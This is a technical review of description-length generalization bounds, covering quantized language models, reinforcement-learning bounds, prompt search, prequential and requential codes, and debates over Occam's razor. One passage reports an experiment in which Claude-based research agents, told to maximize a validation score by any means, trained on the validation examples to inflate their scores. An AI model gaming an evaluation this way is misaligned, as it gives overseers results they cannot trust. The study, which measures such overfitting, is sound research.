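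The bound and the training loss both fell as the models grew. The researchers excluded the 12-billion-parameter model from this result because it failed to quantize properly. They suspect a drop in the learning rate was the cause, since this was the only model taken from the very end of training. The largest remaining model has 6.9 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't test the trend at the size where it would matter most.

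At a fixed 4 bits, C ln V is about 1.5 nats and √(2C) about 0.5 for every model size, so the bound on the gap can't fall below 2 nats. Only the remaining, smaller terms can improve with scale. The variation Σ fell roughly as 0.27 + 8337·N^−0.54, which lowers its term from about 0.28 nats for the smallest model to 0.12 for the largest.

A larger improvement would require fewer bits per parameter as models grow. Finzi and colleagues cite evidence that quantization degrades larger models less. They also give a theoretical argument for this effect based on the curvature of the loss, but acknowledge that nobody has explained why the curvature has the required form. They separately estimate the information in a model from its training run, and by that estimate C itself falls with scale.

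The guarantee covers the prediction of single tokens after contexts from the training text. When a model writes an essay, it continues its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes absent from the training text. A low expected loss on the next token doesn't limit how such errors build up or ensure that the essay is true or useful. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a bound on the quality of generated text might be more relevant.

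A guarantee about known contexts is enough for some uses, such as antibody design, where biologists often start from an existing sequence of amino acids and change one position at a time. Lotfi and colleagues trained models on antibody sequences and got a bound of 1.62 bits for a model with 94 million parameters, compared with 4.86 bits for guessing.

### Describing only a weight update

When training starts from an existing model, that model can be part of the decoder, so the description only has to cover the changes to it.

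Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to a common way of improving a model's reasoning. The model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Each example is a whole problem, so the independence assumption is plausible again, and the loss is whether the answer is wrong.

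The new difficulty is that the model samples its answers at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. Zhu and colleagues rewrite the sampling so that the randomness comes from outside. They add noise from a fixed distribution, called Gumbel noise, to the score of every token and pick the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the answer is now a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the weights. With m problems and n answers to each, the accuracy on new problems is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

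measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · sqrt( (L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

To get a short description, they first trained a "teacher" without limiting its size, then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers. Both started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Training the student adjusted only 16 numbers in each of 249 places, 3,984 in total. They then rounded each number to one of five values and entropy-coded the result. The teacher's size doesn't affect the bound, which depends only on the student.

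The last column of the table gives the margin from the formula at δ = 0.05. This margin includes 2.2 points because accuracy was measured on a sample of 4,096 problems.

| Task | Training problems | Description length | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.4 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 |

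The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training the 3,984 numbers by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average.

The 51-point gain is on database queries, where the base model was right only about 5% of the time. Some of the gain may come from learning the required answer format, because the checker accepts only answers inside prescribed tags.

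The proof also requires that the base model not depend on the training problems. Several of the problem collections were public years before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026. If its developers trained it on some of the same problems, the decoder was not fixed before the data were drawn, and the theorem doesn't apply.

A test set of 4,096 problems kept out of training would give a tighter bound for the student, with a margin of 1.9 points by Hoeffding's inequality. The description-length bound is looser, but it links the small gap to the fact that a few thousand bits are enough to describe what the model learned.

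This link is much weaker when nothing has been learned from the data. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) freeze a language model and a sparse autoencoder, which represents the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Their code lists only which features are active on held-out text, and the bound becomes informative at about 50,000 samples. They concede that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound for the frozen model, but justify theirs as a source of insight into the model's structure. However, they assume that language models have far more parameters than training tokens, whereas compute-optimal training uses far more tokens than parameters.

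### Prompts as hypotheses

Users can also adapt a language model without changing its weights, by searching for a prompt that works well on some labelled examples. The prompt is then the hypothesis, and another language model can supply the prior. If that model assigns the prompt probability P, the prompt's description length is log2(1/P) bits, so natural wording has a shorter description than odd wording.

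Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, credit this idea to Akinwande and colleagues, who in 2023 used thousands of examples to obtain bounds for image classifiers that were within a few points of the test error. Madras and colleagues tried it with only 150 to 300 examples, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments are hate speech. An automatic search proposed prompts and picked the one with the lowest bound, which holds with 90% confidence.

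| Prior | Search minimized | Description length | Training error | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No introductory text | Bound | 64 bits | 13.3% | 88.2% | 14.9% |
| Text naming the task | Bound | 25 bits | 13.1% | 46.8% | 11.2% |
| Text naming the task | Training error | 120 bits | 8.7% | 163% | 14.1% |

In the second row, the language model used as the prior was first given a sentence saying that the task was hate-speech detection. This made the winning prompt, "Is this hate speech?", much more probable. The prompt in the last row is a long definition with a list of protected characteristics. It had the lowest training error but a higher test error than the short question, which is consistent with overfitting. However, the 95% confidence intervals of the test errors overlap, so the difference doesn't support a firm conclusion. The best bound is only slightly below the 50%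 error of a coin flip.

### Research agents that reuse a validation set

AI agents that develop models may compare hundreds of them on the same held-out data (the validation set), so the coin-flip problem arises again. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether short descriptions explain why this reuse often causes little overfitting.

They used instances of the language model Claude Opus in three roles. An "explorer" wrote training code, trained models and saw their validation scores. A "compressor" summarized the explorer's method in a few tokens. A "reproducer" received this summary and the training data, but neither the validation set nor the explorer's code, and trained a model of its own. Only the summary could carry information from the validation set to that model. If it has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of size V, and the validation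 set has n examples, the gap for the reproducer's model is at most

sqrt( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

On eight datasets, including tables, images and text, the explorers set a new best validation score 41 times. With summaries of 32 tokens, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, in 38 cases. One explorer's language model differed from the default in about 30 choices, and a 16-token summary was enough to reproduce its performance. With 8 tokens, performance fell sharply. With no summary, the reproducers only matched the explorer's first attempt.

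The formula gives a loose guarantee. For a 32-token summary, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, it allows a gap of 20 points. Bertran and colleagues point out that it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, even though the summaries all use the same technical shorthand. The guarantee covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

A second experiment gives tighter guarantees that do cover the explorer. After each submission, the explorer learned only whether the new model was the best so far. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the seventh best model depends on the validation set only through the positions of those improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, which leaves about 14 million possible patterns, or 24 bits. For 5,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.7 points. A sharper inequality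 gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points across five classification tasks, where validation scores differed from scores on separate holdout data by at most 1.9 points. Explorers given one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout data as those that saw full scores.

Bertran and colleagues also provoked overfitting on purpose. They gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. Many explorers then trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer in all 38 cases, and in 6 of the other 64. The description-length account predicts this, because a short summary can't hold the labels of thousands of validation examples. But training directly on the validation set is an extreme form of overfitting, and the experiment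 doesn't show that failed reproduction would reveal milder forms.

Both guarantees also assume that the language model behind the agents contains no information about the validation examples. Some of the datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, have been public for more than a decade, so Claude may have been trained on parts of them. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and very short summaries failed. They suggest repeating the test on data collected after the language model's training ended.

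## Coding the training run instead of the weights

Anyone who has the training program, its random seed and the training data can repeat a training run and get exactly the same weights. A description of the data therefore also describes the network, if the program and seed are fixed in advance. The length of this description doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, N.

### A sender and a receiver who train the same network

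The prequential code, short for "predictive sequential", uses this idea and dates back to the statistician Philip Dawid's work in 1984. Suppose a sender has 50,000 labelled pictures, and a receiver has the same pictures without the labels. Both have the same untrained network and training program.

The network assigns a probability to each category for the first picture. The sender uses these probabilities to encode the true label, and a label with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits. If the untrained network gives each of ten categories a probability of 10%, the first label takes 3.3 bits. The receiver computes the same probabilities and decodes the label. Both then train their copies of the network on the labelled picture and use the updated copies, which are still identical, to encode and decode the second label. After the last label, the receiver has all the labels and the trained network,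 although the sender never transmitted any weights.

If p_i is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of picture i before training on it, the total length is

L_preq = Σ log2(1/p_i), with i running from 1 to m

Each term is the network's cross-entropy loss on a new example, measured in bits. A label the network gives 90% probability takes 0.15 bits, and one it gives 1% takes 6.6 bits. L_preq is the area under the curve of this loss plotted against the number of examples seen, so networks that learn from few examples have short codes.

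Retraining after every picture would take too long, so in practice the sender and receiver work in blocks. They encode the first block with equal probabilities for all categories, and each later block with a network trained on all the earlier ones.

### Prequential and variational codes in 2018

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this code to test whether deep networks compress their training labels, counting the bits needed to describe the network. They compared it with a variational code, which sends a distribution over weights and then the labels. By the bits-back argument, sending the distribution takes a number of bits equal to its KL divergence from a prior. Variational training directly minimizes the total length of the variational code, so one would expect that code to compress well.

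| Code | MNIST bits | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| 32 bits per weight | Over 8.6 million | 98.4% | Over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Pruned and quantized weights | Over 400,000 | 98.4% | Over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | Over 9,280 | 90% | Over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
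| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The figures marked "over" count only the bits for the weights, not the labels. The prequential code was the shortest on both datasets, and the networks that produced it had the highest accuracy or tied for it. The variational code favoured small networks with lower accuracy.

Blier and Ollivier could not explain why the variational code compressed so poorly, even though it was optimized to minimize code length. The optimization may have been imperfect, or the normal distributions they used for the weights may have been too simple. Changing the prior made little difference.

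The prequential code can be inefficient at first, because a large network can predict badly after training on only a few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network tested needed 1,000 images before it encoded new labels in fewer bits than a plain list would, and 5,000 before it had made up for the extra bits it used on the early labels. Switching between models during the transmission shortened the code.

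The description-length bound can't use the length of 45,300 bits, because the receiver needs the training pictures to decode the network, and the theorem requires a decoder that doesn't depend on the sample. It therefore doesn't justify the bound of 0.56 on the gap that substituting 45,300 for L would give. Sending the uncompressed pictures as well would take over a billion bits, and for 50,000 examples the bound becomes vacuous at 144,000.

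For a language model, the code covers the whole training text, so the receiver needs nothing else from the sample. This makes the code valid but far too long to give a useful bound. With 20 training tokens per parameter and an average loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, the code takes 58 bits per parameter, while storing each parameter at full precision takes 32 bits.

### Subtracting the cost of the data

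Most of those bits describe unpredictable details of the text rather than anything the model learned. A common way to remove them is to subtract the number of bits that the final model would need for the same data. This difference is called the regret:

R = L_preq − L_final

In an invented example with 1,000 labels, the first 100 labels take 1 bit each, the next 100 take 0.5 bits each, and the remaining 800 take 0.1 bits each. The prequential code is 230 bits long. If the final network needs 0.1 bits per label, it could encode all the labels in 100 bits, so the regret is 130 bits. On the plot, the regret is the area between the online loss curve and the final loss.

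Blier and Ollivier interpret the difference as the information the trained weights contain about the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same subtraction to estimate a model's description length. But the regret is not the length of any known codeword for the model. All 230 bits in the example encode labels, and a receiver could not rebuild the network from any 130 of them.

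The usual justification comes from Kolmogorov complexity. Up to small terms, the length of the shortest program for a model equals the length of the shortest program for the data and model together, minus the length of the shortest program for the data given the model. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain why this doesn't make the regret an upper limit on the model's complexity. L_preq is an upper limit on the length for the data and model together, but L_final is also an upper limit, on the length for the data given the model, so subtracting it can remove too much. For example, if the data contain a regularity that the final model missed, a program shorter than L_final could encode the data given the model. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take far longer to run than the original training.

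Unlike a code length, the regret can be negative. This happens if the final model fits the training data worse than the earlier models predicted it.

### An estimate that grows with the square root of model size

In their 2025 study of compute-optimal language models, Finzi and colleagues used the regret to estimate how much information the Pythia models had absorbed from their training text. A power law fitted to the results gave about

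6 × 10^5 · N^0.5 bits

with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. A model four times as large, trained on four times as much text, would therefore contain only about twice as much information.

The scaling law for the loss, E + A/N^α + B/k^β after k tokens, predicts similar growth. When we subtract the final loss, after D tokens, the first two terms cancel because they don't depend on k. Adding up the remaining differences over the training run gives approximately

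B · β/(1 − β) · D^(1−β)

With β = 0.37, the information grows as D^0.63. Since D is proportional to N in compute-optimal training, the information per parameter falls as models grow. The measured exponent of 0.5 is slightly lower, but the scaling law only approximates the loss during training.

For the models in the study, the estimate is larger than the size of the quantized weights. By the fitted formula, it is about 19 bits per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 7 for one with 6.9 billion. It would drop below 4 bits per parameter only at 20 to 30 billion parameters, beyond the largest Pythia model. The generalization bounds that Finzi and colleagues calculated from the estimate were therefore looser than those from quantization, but they improved faster with model size. The bounds calculated from the estimate aren't guarantees, because the regret is not a valid code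 length.

### Does the regret track the generalization gap?

A quantity that isn't a code length could still predict which networks generalize well. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues tested whether the regret does. They trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay and random seed. Each network trained on a random subset of 15,000 images, divided into up to 40 blocks of increasing size.

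For the networks with a training accuracy above 85%, they then calculated the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when all points lie on a rising straight line. The correlation between the regret and the generalization gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in cross-entropy or in classification error. Kendall's τ was 0.68 and 0.69, respectively. An estimate of the information that the weights contain about the training set had much lower Pearson correlations with the gap, 0.25 and 0.08.

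The correlations were again about 0.9 or higher across 99 networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training pictures, with varying depth, weight decay and dropout. The three networks with negative regret were small and had so much weight decay that they got more than three quarters of the training pictures wrong.

Part of this correlation is built into the definition. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a related measure that subtracts the final model's loss on test data instead of training data. Per training example, the two measures differ by exactly the generalization gap in cross-entropy:

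R/m = (L_preq/m − test loss) + (test loss − training loss)

The first bracket is the excess description length per example, and the second is the gap that the regret is supposed to predict. A positive correlation is therefore less surprising than it would be for an unrelated measure, though it could still have been low if the first bracket had varied a lot in the opposite direction from the second.

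Regret and excess description length differ on random labels. A network that memorizes 50,000 random labels from ten categories has a prequential code of at least about 166,000 bits and a final training loss near zero, so its regret is also at least about 166,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues argue that its excess description length is about zero, because nothing the network learned helps with new labels. That holds only if the network's predictions on new pictures stay close to uniform, and memorizing networks are often confident in wrong answers. Regret is closer to what is needed for a generalization bound, because the bound has to count memorized labels.

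The prequential code also resembles an ordinary validation test, because the network encodes each block before training on it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the last block contains about an eighth of the pictures, and a network trained on the rest encodes it. Subtracting the final training loss from the loss on that block would already give a reasonable estimate of the gap. Yang and colleagues compare the regret with measures based on mutual information, but not with this simpler estimate.

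### A theorem that excludes no number of errors

In Theorem 5.3, Yang and colleagues also derive a generalization bound from the regret. It builds on a 2003 result by Avrim Blum and John Langford, which uses a random split of m + n labelled examples into m for training and n for testing. The decoder may use all m + n inputs, as long as it doesn't depend on the split. This solves the problem that a prequential receiver needs the training pictures.

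However, the receiver also has to know which of the pictures to train on. The proof therefore includes the split in the description and gives every possible split the same probability. If C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m examples out of m + n, stating the split takes

log2 C(m+n, m) bits

For 15,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, this is about 24,000 bits, before adding anything for the regret.

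The cost of the split is enough to make the bound vacuous. Suppose a classifier makes a errors on the training examples and b on the test examples. Blum and Langford's theorem excludes this outcome only if a random split of the a + b errors would put at least b of them in the test set with a probability below the description's share of δ. They call this probability Bucket(m, n, a, b). In the worst case, all n test examples are wrong, and the formula simplifies to

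Bucket(m, n, a, n) = C(n+a, n) / C(m+n, n)

The numerator is at least 1, and C(m+n, n) equals C(m+n, m), so this probability is at least 1/C(m+n, m). The share of δ in Theorem 5.3 is

δ / (2 · C(m+n, m)) · 2^(−2E[R]/δ)

where E[R] is the expected regret. The theorem assumes that the regret is not negative, so this share is always less than half of 1/C(m+n, m). It is therefore too small to exclude even the worst case. The theorem is true, but it only guarantees that a network makes at most n errors on n test examples, whatever the values of m, n, δ and the regret.

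Four pictures can be split into two for training and two for testing in six ways. If a classifier gets two of the four wrong, the chance that both are in the test set is 1/6. The share of δ is at most δ/12, which is smaller, so the theorem can't rule out a classifier that is right on both training pictures and wrong on both test pictures.

The bits needed to specify the split would also be enough to list a memorizer for every possible split, each right on its own training examples and wrong on all other examples. One of these memorizers always matches the split that actually occurs, so a valid bound for a code of this length must allow for that memorizer's generalization gap.

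A second theorem, for randomized training, includes the same term for the split and is also vacuous. It bounds the kl divergence between the training error and the error on all m + n examples. That divergence can never exceed ln((m+n)/m), but the split term alone is (1/m) ln C(m+n, m), which is at least as large.

Removing the split would not be enough to make either theorem useful in practice, because both multiply the expected regret by 2/δ, which is 200 at δ = 0.01. A regret of 1 bit per training example would count as 200 bits per example.

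The correlation doesn't depend on these theorems. It shows that the regret ranks residual networks well on two image collections, and researchers can calculate the regret without a separate test set. The correlation supports using the regret to estimate the gap, but provides no guarantee for any of the networks.

### Training a student on its own samples

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn a training run into a valid and much shorter code for a language model. The prequential code has to reproduce the exact training text, even though another text from the same source would usually have trained an equally good model. Requential coding only has to send some text that trains the model well.

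The method uses two models, a teacher and a student. Only the sender has the teacher, which trains on real data. The sender and receiver each have a copy of the student, the model that the code describes. They also share a random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of samples from the student.

At each step, the sender uses the teacher to select one sample from the list and transmits only its number. The receiver generates the sample with that number, and both train their copies of the student on it. The selection rule gives the chosen samples the same probabilities as samples from the teacher. The student therefore learns to imitate the teacher (distillation) while training only on text it generated itself.

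The simplest selection rule is rejection sampling. Suppose the student assigns probability 1/2 each to "cup" and "mug" as the next word, while the teacher assigns 3/4 to "cup" and 1/4 to "mug". The sender goes through the student's samples, accepts every "cup", and accepts each "mug" with probability 1/3. Among the accepted words, "cup" is three times as common as "mug", which matches the teacher's probabilities.

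With a more efficient rule, the average number of bits for a selection is close to the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution Q and the student's distribution P. In the example, this is

(3/4) · log2(3/2) + (1/4) · log2(1/2) = 0.19 bits

Encoding one particular word with the student's probabilities would take 1 bit. If the teacher and student agreed exactly, the sender could always choose the first sample, however unpredictable the text was.

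Each message selects a whole batch of text, not a single word. For T training steps, the expected code length, added up along the run, is at most

Σ [ KL(Q_t‖P_t) + 2 log2(1 + KL(Q_t‖P_t)) + 5.21 ], with t running from 0 to T − 1

The last two terms come mostly from writing the sample's number in a prefix-free code. They are negligible for batches of half a million tokens, so the length is essentially the total disagreement between teacher and student during training. It has no term for the number of parameters or the entropy of the training text.

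The generalization bound depends on the code's actual length, not its expected length. Qiu and colleagues prove that the difference is usually small. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimate that the difference is below 1% of the total with 99% probability.

Two changes to the teacher also shorten the code. The first is to average the teacher's weights over recent training steps, which removes random fluctuations that the student would otherwise have to follow. The second is to occasionally reset the teacher to the student's weights and train it on real data until it recovers its previous loss. This usually gives an equally good teacher that is closer to the student.

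### Larger models with shorter codes

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. It was shorter than the weights stored at 4 bits each, while the prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each. The regret was also larger than the requential code length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports a similar comparison over a wider range of data, where the regret was typically several times the requential code length but correlated well with it.

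Larger models also had shorter codes when compared at the same loss. On three collections of text and images, Qiu and colleagues measured how many bits models of different sizes needed to reach the final loss of the smallest one. The number of bits fell as the number of parameters rose about a hundredfold. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer selections to reach the same loss.

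Ensembles showed the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues trained up to eight networks with 77 million parameters each on the same selected samples and averaged their predictions, so one sequence of messages describes the whole ensemble. The ensemble of eight reached a single network's final loss with fewer bits than that network needed, although it had eight times as many parameters.

These code lengths are upper bounds on the description length, and larger models have an advantage because decoding repeats the student's training, so their decoders do more computation. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models might also have shorter codes if their decoders could use more computation, for example by running a larger model to encode the training data.

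The code distinguishes learnable structure from random detail. After training on 5 billion tokens each, models of random strings and of simple repeating strings had short codes. Models of images had longer ones, and models of text had the longest.

### The bounds for language models

Because the requential code is prefix-free, its length can replace the size of the quantized weights in the token-level bound for compute-optimal models. D is then the number of real tokens the teacher trained on, and the training loss is the student's loss on those tokens.

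For a compute-optimal model with 247 million parameters trained on OpenWebText, the bound on the gap is 0.26 nats per token. By the formula, this requires a code of less than half a bit per parameter. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits would give a bound of at least 1.16 nats, even if it caused no loss of accuracy. The tokens here are single characters from a set of 96, so uniform random guessing gives a loss of only 4.56 nats. The 0.26-nat bound is therefore not directly comparable with the bounds of more than 2 nats for the Pythia models, which use a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

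The bounds also improved as models grew to about 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text tokenized with the larger GPT-2 vocabulary. In compute-optimal training, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power law, excluding the smallest models. If this continued indefinitely, the bound on the gap would go to zero. The earlier estimate from the regret suggested the same trend but did not provide a valid code.

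With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText, the upper bound on the expected loss also fell as models grew, from 1.51 nats at 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 nats at 247 million.

Another experiment repeated the same 100 million tokens many times. The training loss kept falling, but the code grew with every pass because the student kept receiving new selections. The bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, which matches the gradual overfitting in the test loss. A code for the final weights at a fixed number of bits per parameter would have stayed the same length.

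The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher or a model trained in the usual way. To describe an existing model, one must first distil it into a student, which may predict less well. The bound accounts for this by using the student's training loss. Measuring the code length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training because it requires training both models, whereas quantization can start from finished weights.

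Sending the model takes far more computation than measuring its code length. To select a batch whose KL divergence is k bits, the sender must examine about 2^k samples. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters has a code of 1 bit per parameter and trains on 3,800 batches. Each selection then takes about 26,000 bits on average, and no computer could examine 2^26,000 samples. Dividing the batches into small blocks makes the search faster but adds several bits per block. Decoding is no slower than ordinary training, because the receiver only generates the selected samples.

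The generalization bound requires only that the code exist and its length be known, so nobody has to carry out the search. Qiu and colleagues measure the length by drawing the training samples directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution of training data as the full procedure.

The code may still be much longer than necessary, because it adds bits at every step and never removes any, even if the student later forgets what it learned from them. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a code could leave out the bits for forgotten information.

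## What the bounds explain, and whether they justify Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The description-length bound seems to support it, because when two hypotheses have the same training error, the one with the shorter description gets the better guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David present the bound as one possible justification of the razor, but raise an objection to their own argument.

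### Three bits or 100,000

Suppose two picture classifiers, A and B, make the same number of training errors, but A has a much shorter description. Someone could have chosen a different language, in which A takes 100,000 bits and B takes 3. For 50,000 pictures and δ = 0.01, the bound on the gap in that language is 83 percentage points for A and 0.82 points for B. The bound therefore favours A in the first language and B in the second.

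The two guarantees are compatible because both are upper limits, and a classifier with a true gap of half a point satisfies both. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The guarantee comes from fixing the description language before seeing the training data. At most eight hypotheses can have 3-bit descriptions, and if those eight are chosen in advance, a bad one among them is unlikely to fit 50,000 pictures by luck.

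This argument doesn't require the eight to be simple in the everyday sense. If someone picked a thousand programs in advance, each a million bits long, and gave each a 10-bit codeword, the bound on the gap would be 1.1 points for all of them. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, a note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, makes the same point with a set of mostly very long programs, where a bound holds because the set is small.

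In 1978, the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived guarantees for hypotheses with short descriptions, then added that any other collection with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results (Sterkenburg, 2023, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*).

General-purpose programming languages leave less freedom. A program in one language can run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so the lengths of the shortest programs for the same task in the two languages differ by at most about the length of an interpreter. But a 10-kilobyte interpreter takes 80,000 bits, more than half the 144,000 bits at which the bound for 50,000 pictures becomes vacuous.

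### The anti-Occam algorithm

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann used a similar observation against treating the 1987 theorem of Blumer and colleagues as a justification of Occam's razor. The theorem shows that finding short hypotheses that fit the data is enough for learning. Its learner in effect searches only the C shortest hypotheses, for some number C, and the proof uses only that number. Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2022) proves a very similar theorem for an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which searches the C most complex hypotheses and needs no more examples. Read the same way, this second theorem would justify preferring complex hypotheses.

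Either search can succeed only if some hypothesis in the restricted set fits the sample. Herrmann argues that the original theorem implicitly relies on this too, because it requires the set to contain hypotheses similar enough to the truth.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the original theorem needs no such assumption. It lets the learner return a hypothesis at least as long as the true rule, so the search always includes the true rule. A learner who doesn't know the rule's length can start with the shortest hypotheses and raise the limit until one fits. Starting with the longest is often impossible, because there is no longest hypothesis when descriptions can be arbitrarily long.

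Keinath-Esmail and Louis still agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Other ways of ordering the hypotheses would also work, as long as the order has a first element and eventually reaches every hypothesis. Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider description length a practical choice when the learner knows little about the problem.

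Their reply shows that some preference is unavoidable. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses can add up to at most 1 only if all but finitely many are tiny, so every code for an infinite class gives most of its hypotheses long descriptions. The mathematics doesn't determine which hypotheses should get the short descriptions.

### Simple classes instead of simple hypotheses

Sterkenburg defends a version of the razor that applies to classes of hypotheses. The VC-dimension of a class, which is the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way, doesn't depend on the language used to describe its members. This version therefore avoids the objection that a hypothesis's description length changes with the choice of language.

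His argument has two premises. The first is that a hypothesis class must have a finite, preferably low, VC-dimension to guarantee that training error is close to expected error and that the hypothesis with the lowest training error is nearly the best in the class. The second is that learners should want these guarantees. If both premises are true, learners should keep the class simple.

The second premise holds only up to a point. The simplest class contains a single hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn. The guarantee also compares the learned hypothesis only with the best one in the class, which may itself predict poorly. Sterkenburg therefore accepts that knowledge of the problem limits how simple the class should be.

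Modern neural networks form very rich classes, so this advice hardly applies to them. A sequel with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026), extends the argument to structural risk minimization. This method divides a rich class into simpler subclasses, gives each a weight in advance, and picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for its subclass. Sterkenburg argues that a learner has to give up some fit for simplicity in this way to get a guarantee for a class with infinite VC-dimension. He proves that minimizing training error alone isn't enough, but acknowledges that he hasn't proved that every other method fails.

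The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity in such cases are indirect appeals to specific facts about the subject. On this view, a preference for straight lines works where the truth is close to a straight line and fails elsewhere. Sterkenburg replies with Grünwald's point that such a preference is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

A calculation with codes supports this answer. As with the parameter code, adding one bit to every codeword frees half of the total weight for short descriptions of some favoured hypotheses. If a favoured hypothesis fits the data, its description may shrink by thousands of bits. If none fits, the extra bit raises the bound for a 1,000-bit hypothesis by only 0.004 percentage points. Adding the bit is therefore worthwhile even for someone who thinks the favoured hypotheses are probably wrong.

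But this works for any favoured set, simple or not, and Sterkenburg's defence of simplicity doesn't extend to description length. The textbook's version of the bound treats each hypothesis as its own class. These classes are all equally simple, so only their weights differ, and Sterkenburg agrees that the theory can't determine which weights are right. The theory supports fixing a preference in advance and weighing it against fit, but preferring hypotheses that are short in an ordinary language needs a separate argument.

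### Why ordinary languages suit real data

One source of justification for preferring short rules is evidence about the data. All learning algorithms, including those that prefer short rules, do equally badly on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible rule (the "no free lunch" theorem). But real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible rules.

The CIFAR-10 labels are far from a uniformly random labelling of the images. A plain list of the 50,000 training labels takes 166,000 bits, while Blier and Ollivier's prequential code takes 45,300. If all labellings were equally likely, a code fixed in advance would save that many bits with probability at most 1 in 2^120,000.

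Wilson cites work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues showing that neural networks, especially large transformers, favour outputs of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that real-world data also tend to have low complexity. This shared tendency would explain why one kind of model can do well on many problems. Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe networks as having an exponential bias towards simpler functions, which offsets the exponentially larger number of complex ones.

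This is a better reason to use ordinary codes than any the theorem provides, and it partly supports Norton's view because it depends on facts about the data. The informative bounds from earlier sections are further evidence. They rely mostly on generic tools such as quantization and arithmetic coding, which would have given vacuous bounds if trained networks had no regularities to exploit. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, the bounds became vacuous.

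### When the shortest total description overfits

Even with a suitable description language, applying Occam's razor requires deciding how much fit to give up for a simpler model. Rissanen's principle minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model, so a bit saved in either counts equally. The generalization bound implies a different trade-off.

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, compare such rates for problems with two categories. Their rule picks the hypothesis that minimizes

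λL + log2 C(m, k)

where k is the number of training errors and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m examples. The second term is the number of bits needed to state which labels the hypothesis gets wrong. With λ = 1, the rule minimizes the total description length.

Their proof uses an example that shows how λ = 1 can fail. Each input is an endless string of bits, and each hypothesis predicts the label by copying one bit of the string. Suppose the first bit differs from the label 10% of the time and every other bit differs from it 25% of the time, independently of the rest. Copying the first bit is then the best hypothesis, and the code describes it in about 3 bits.

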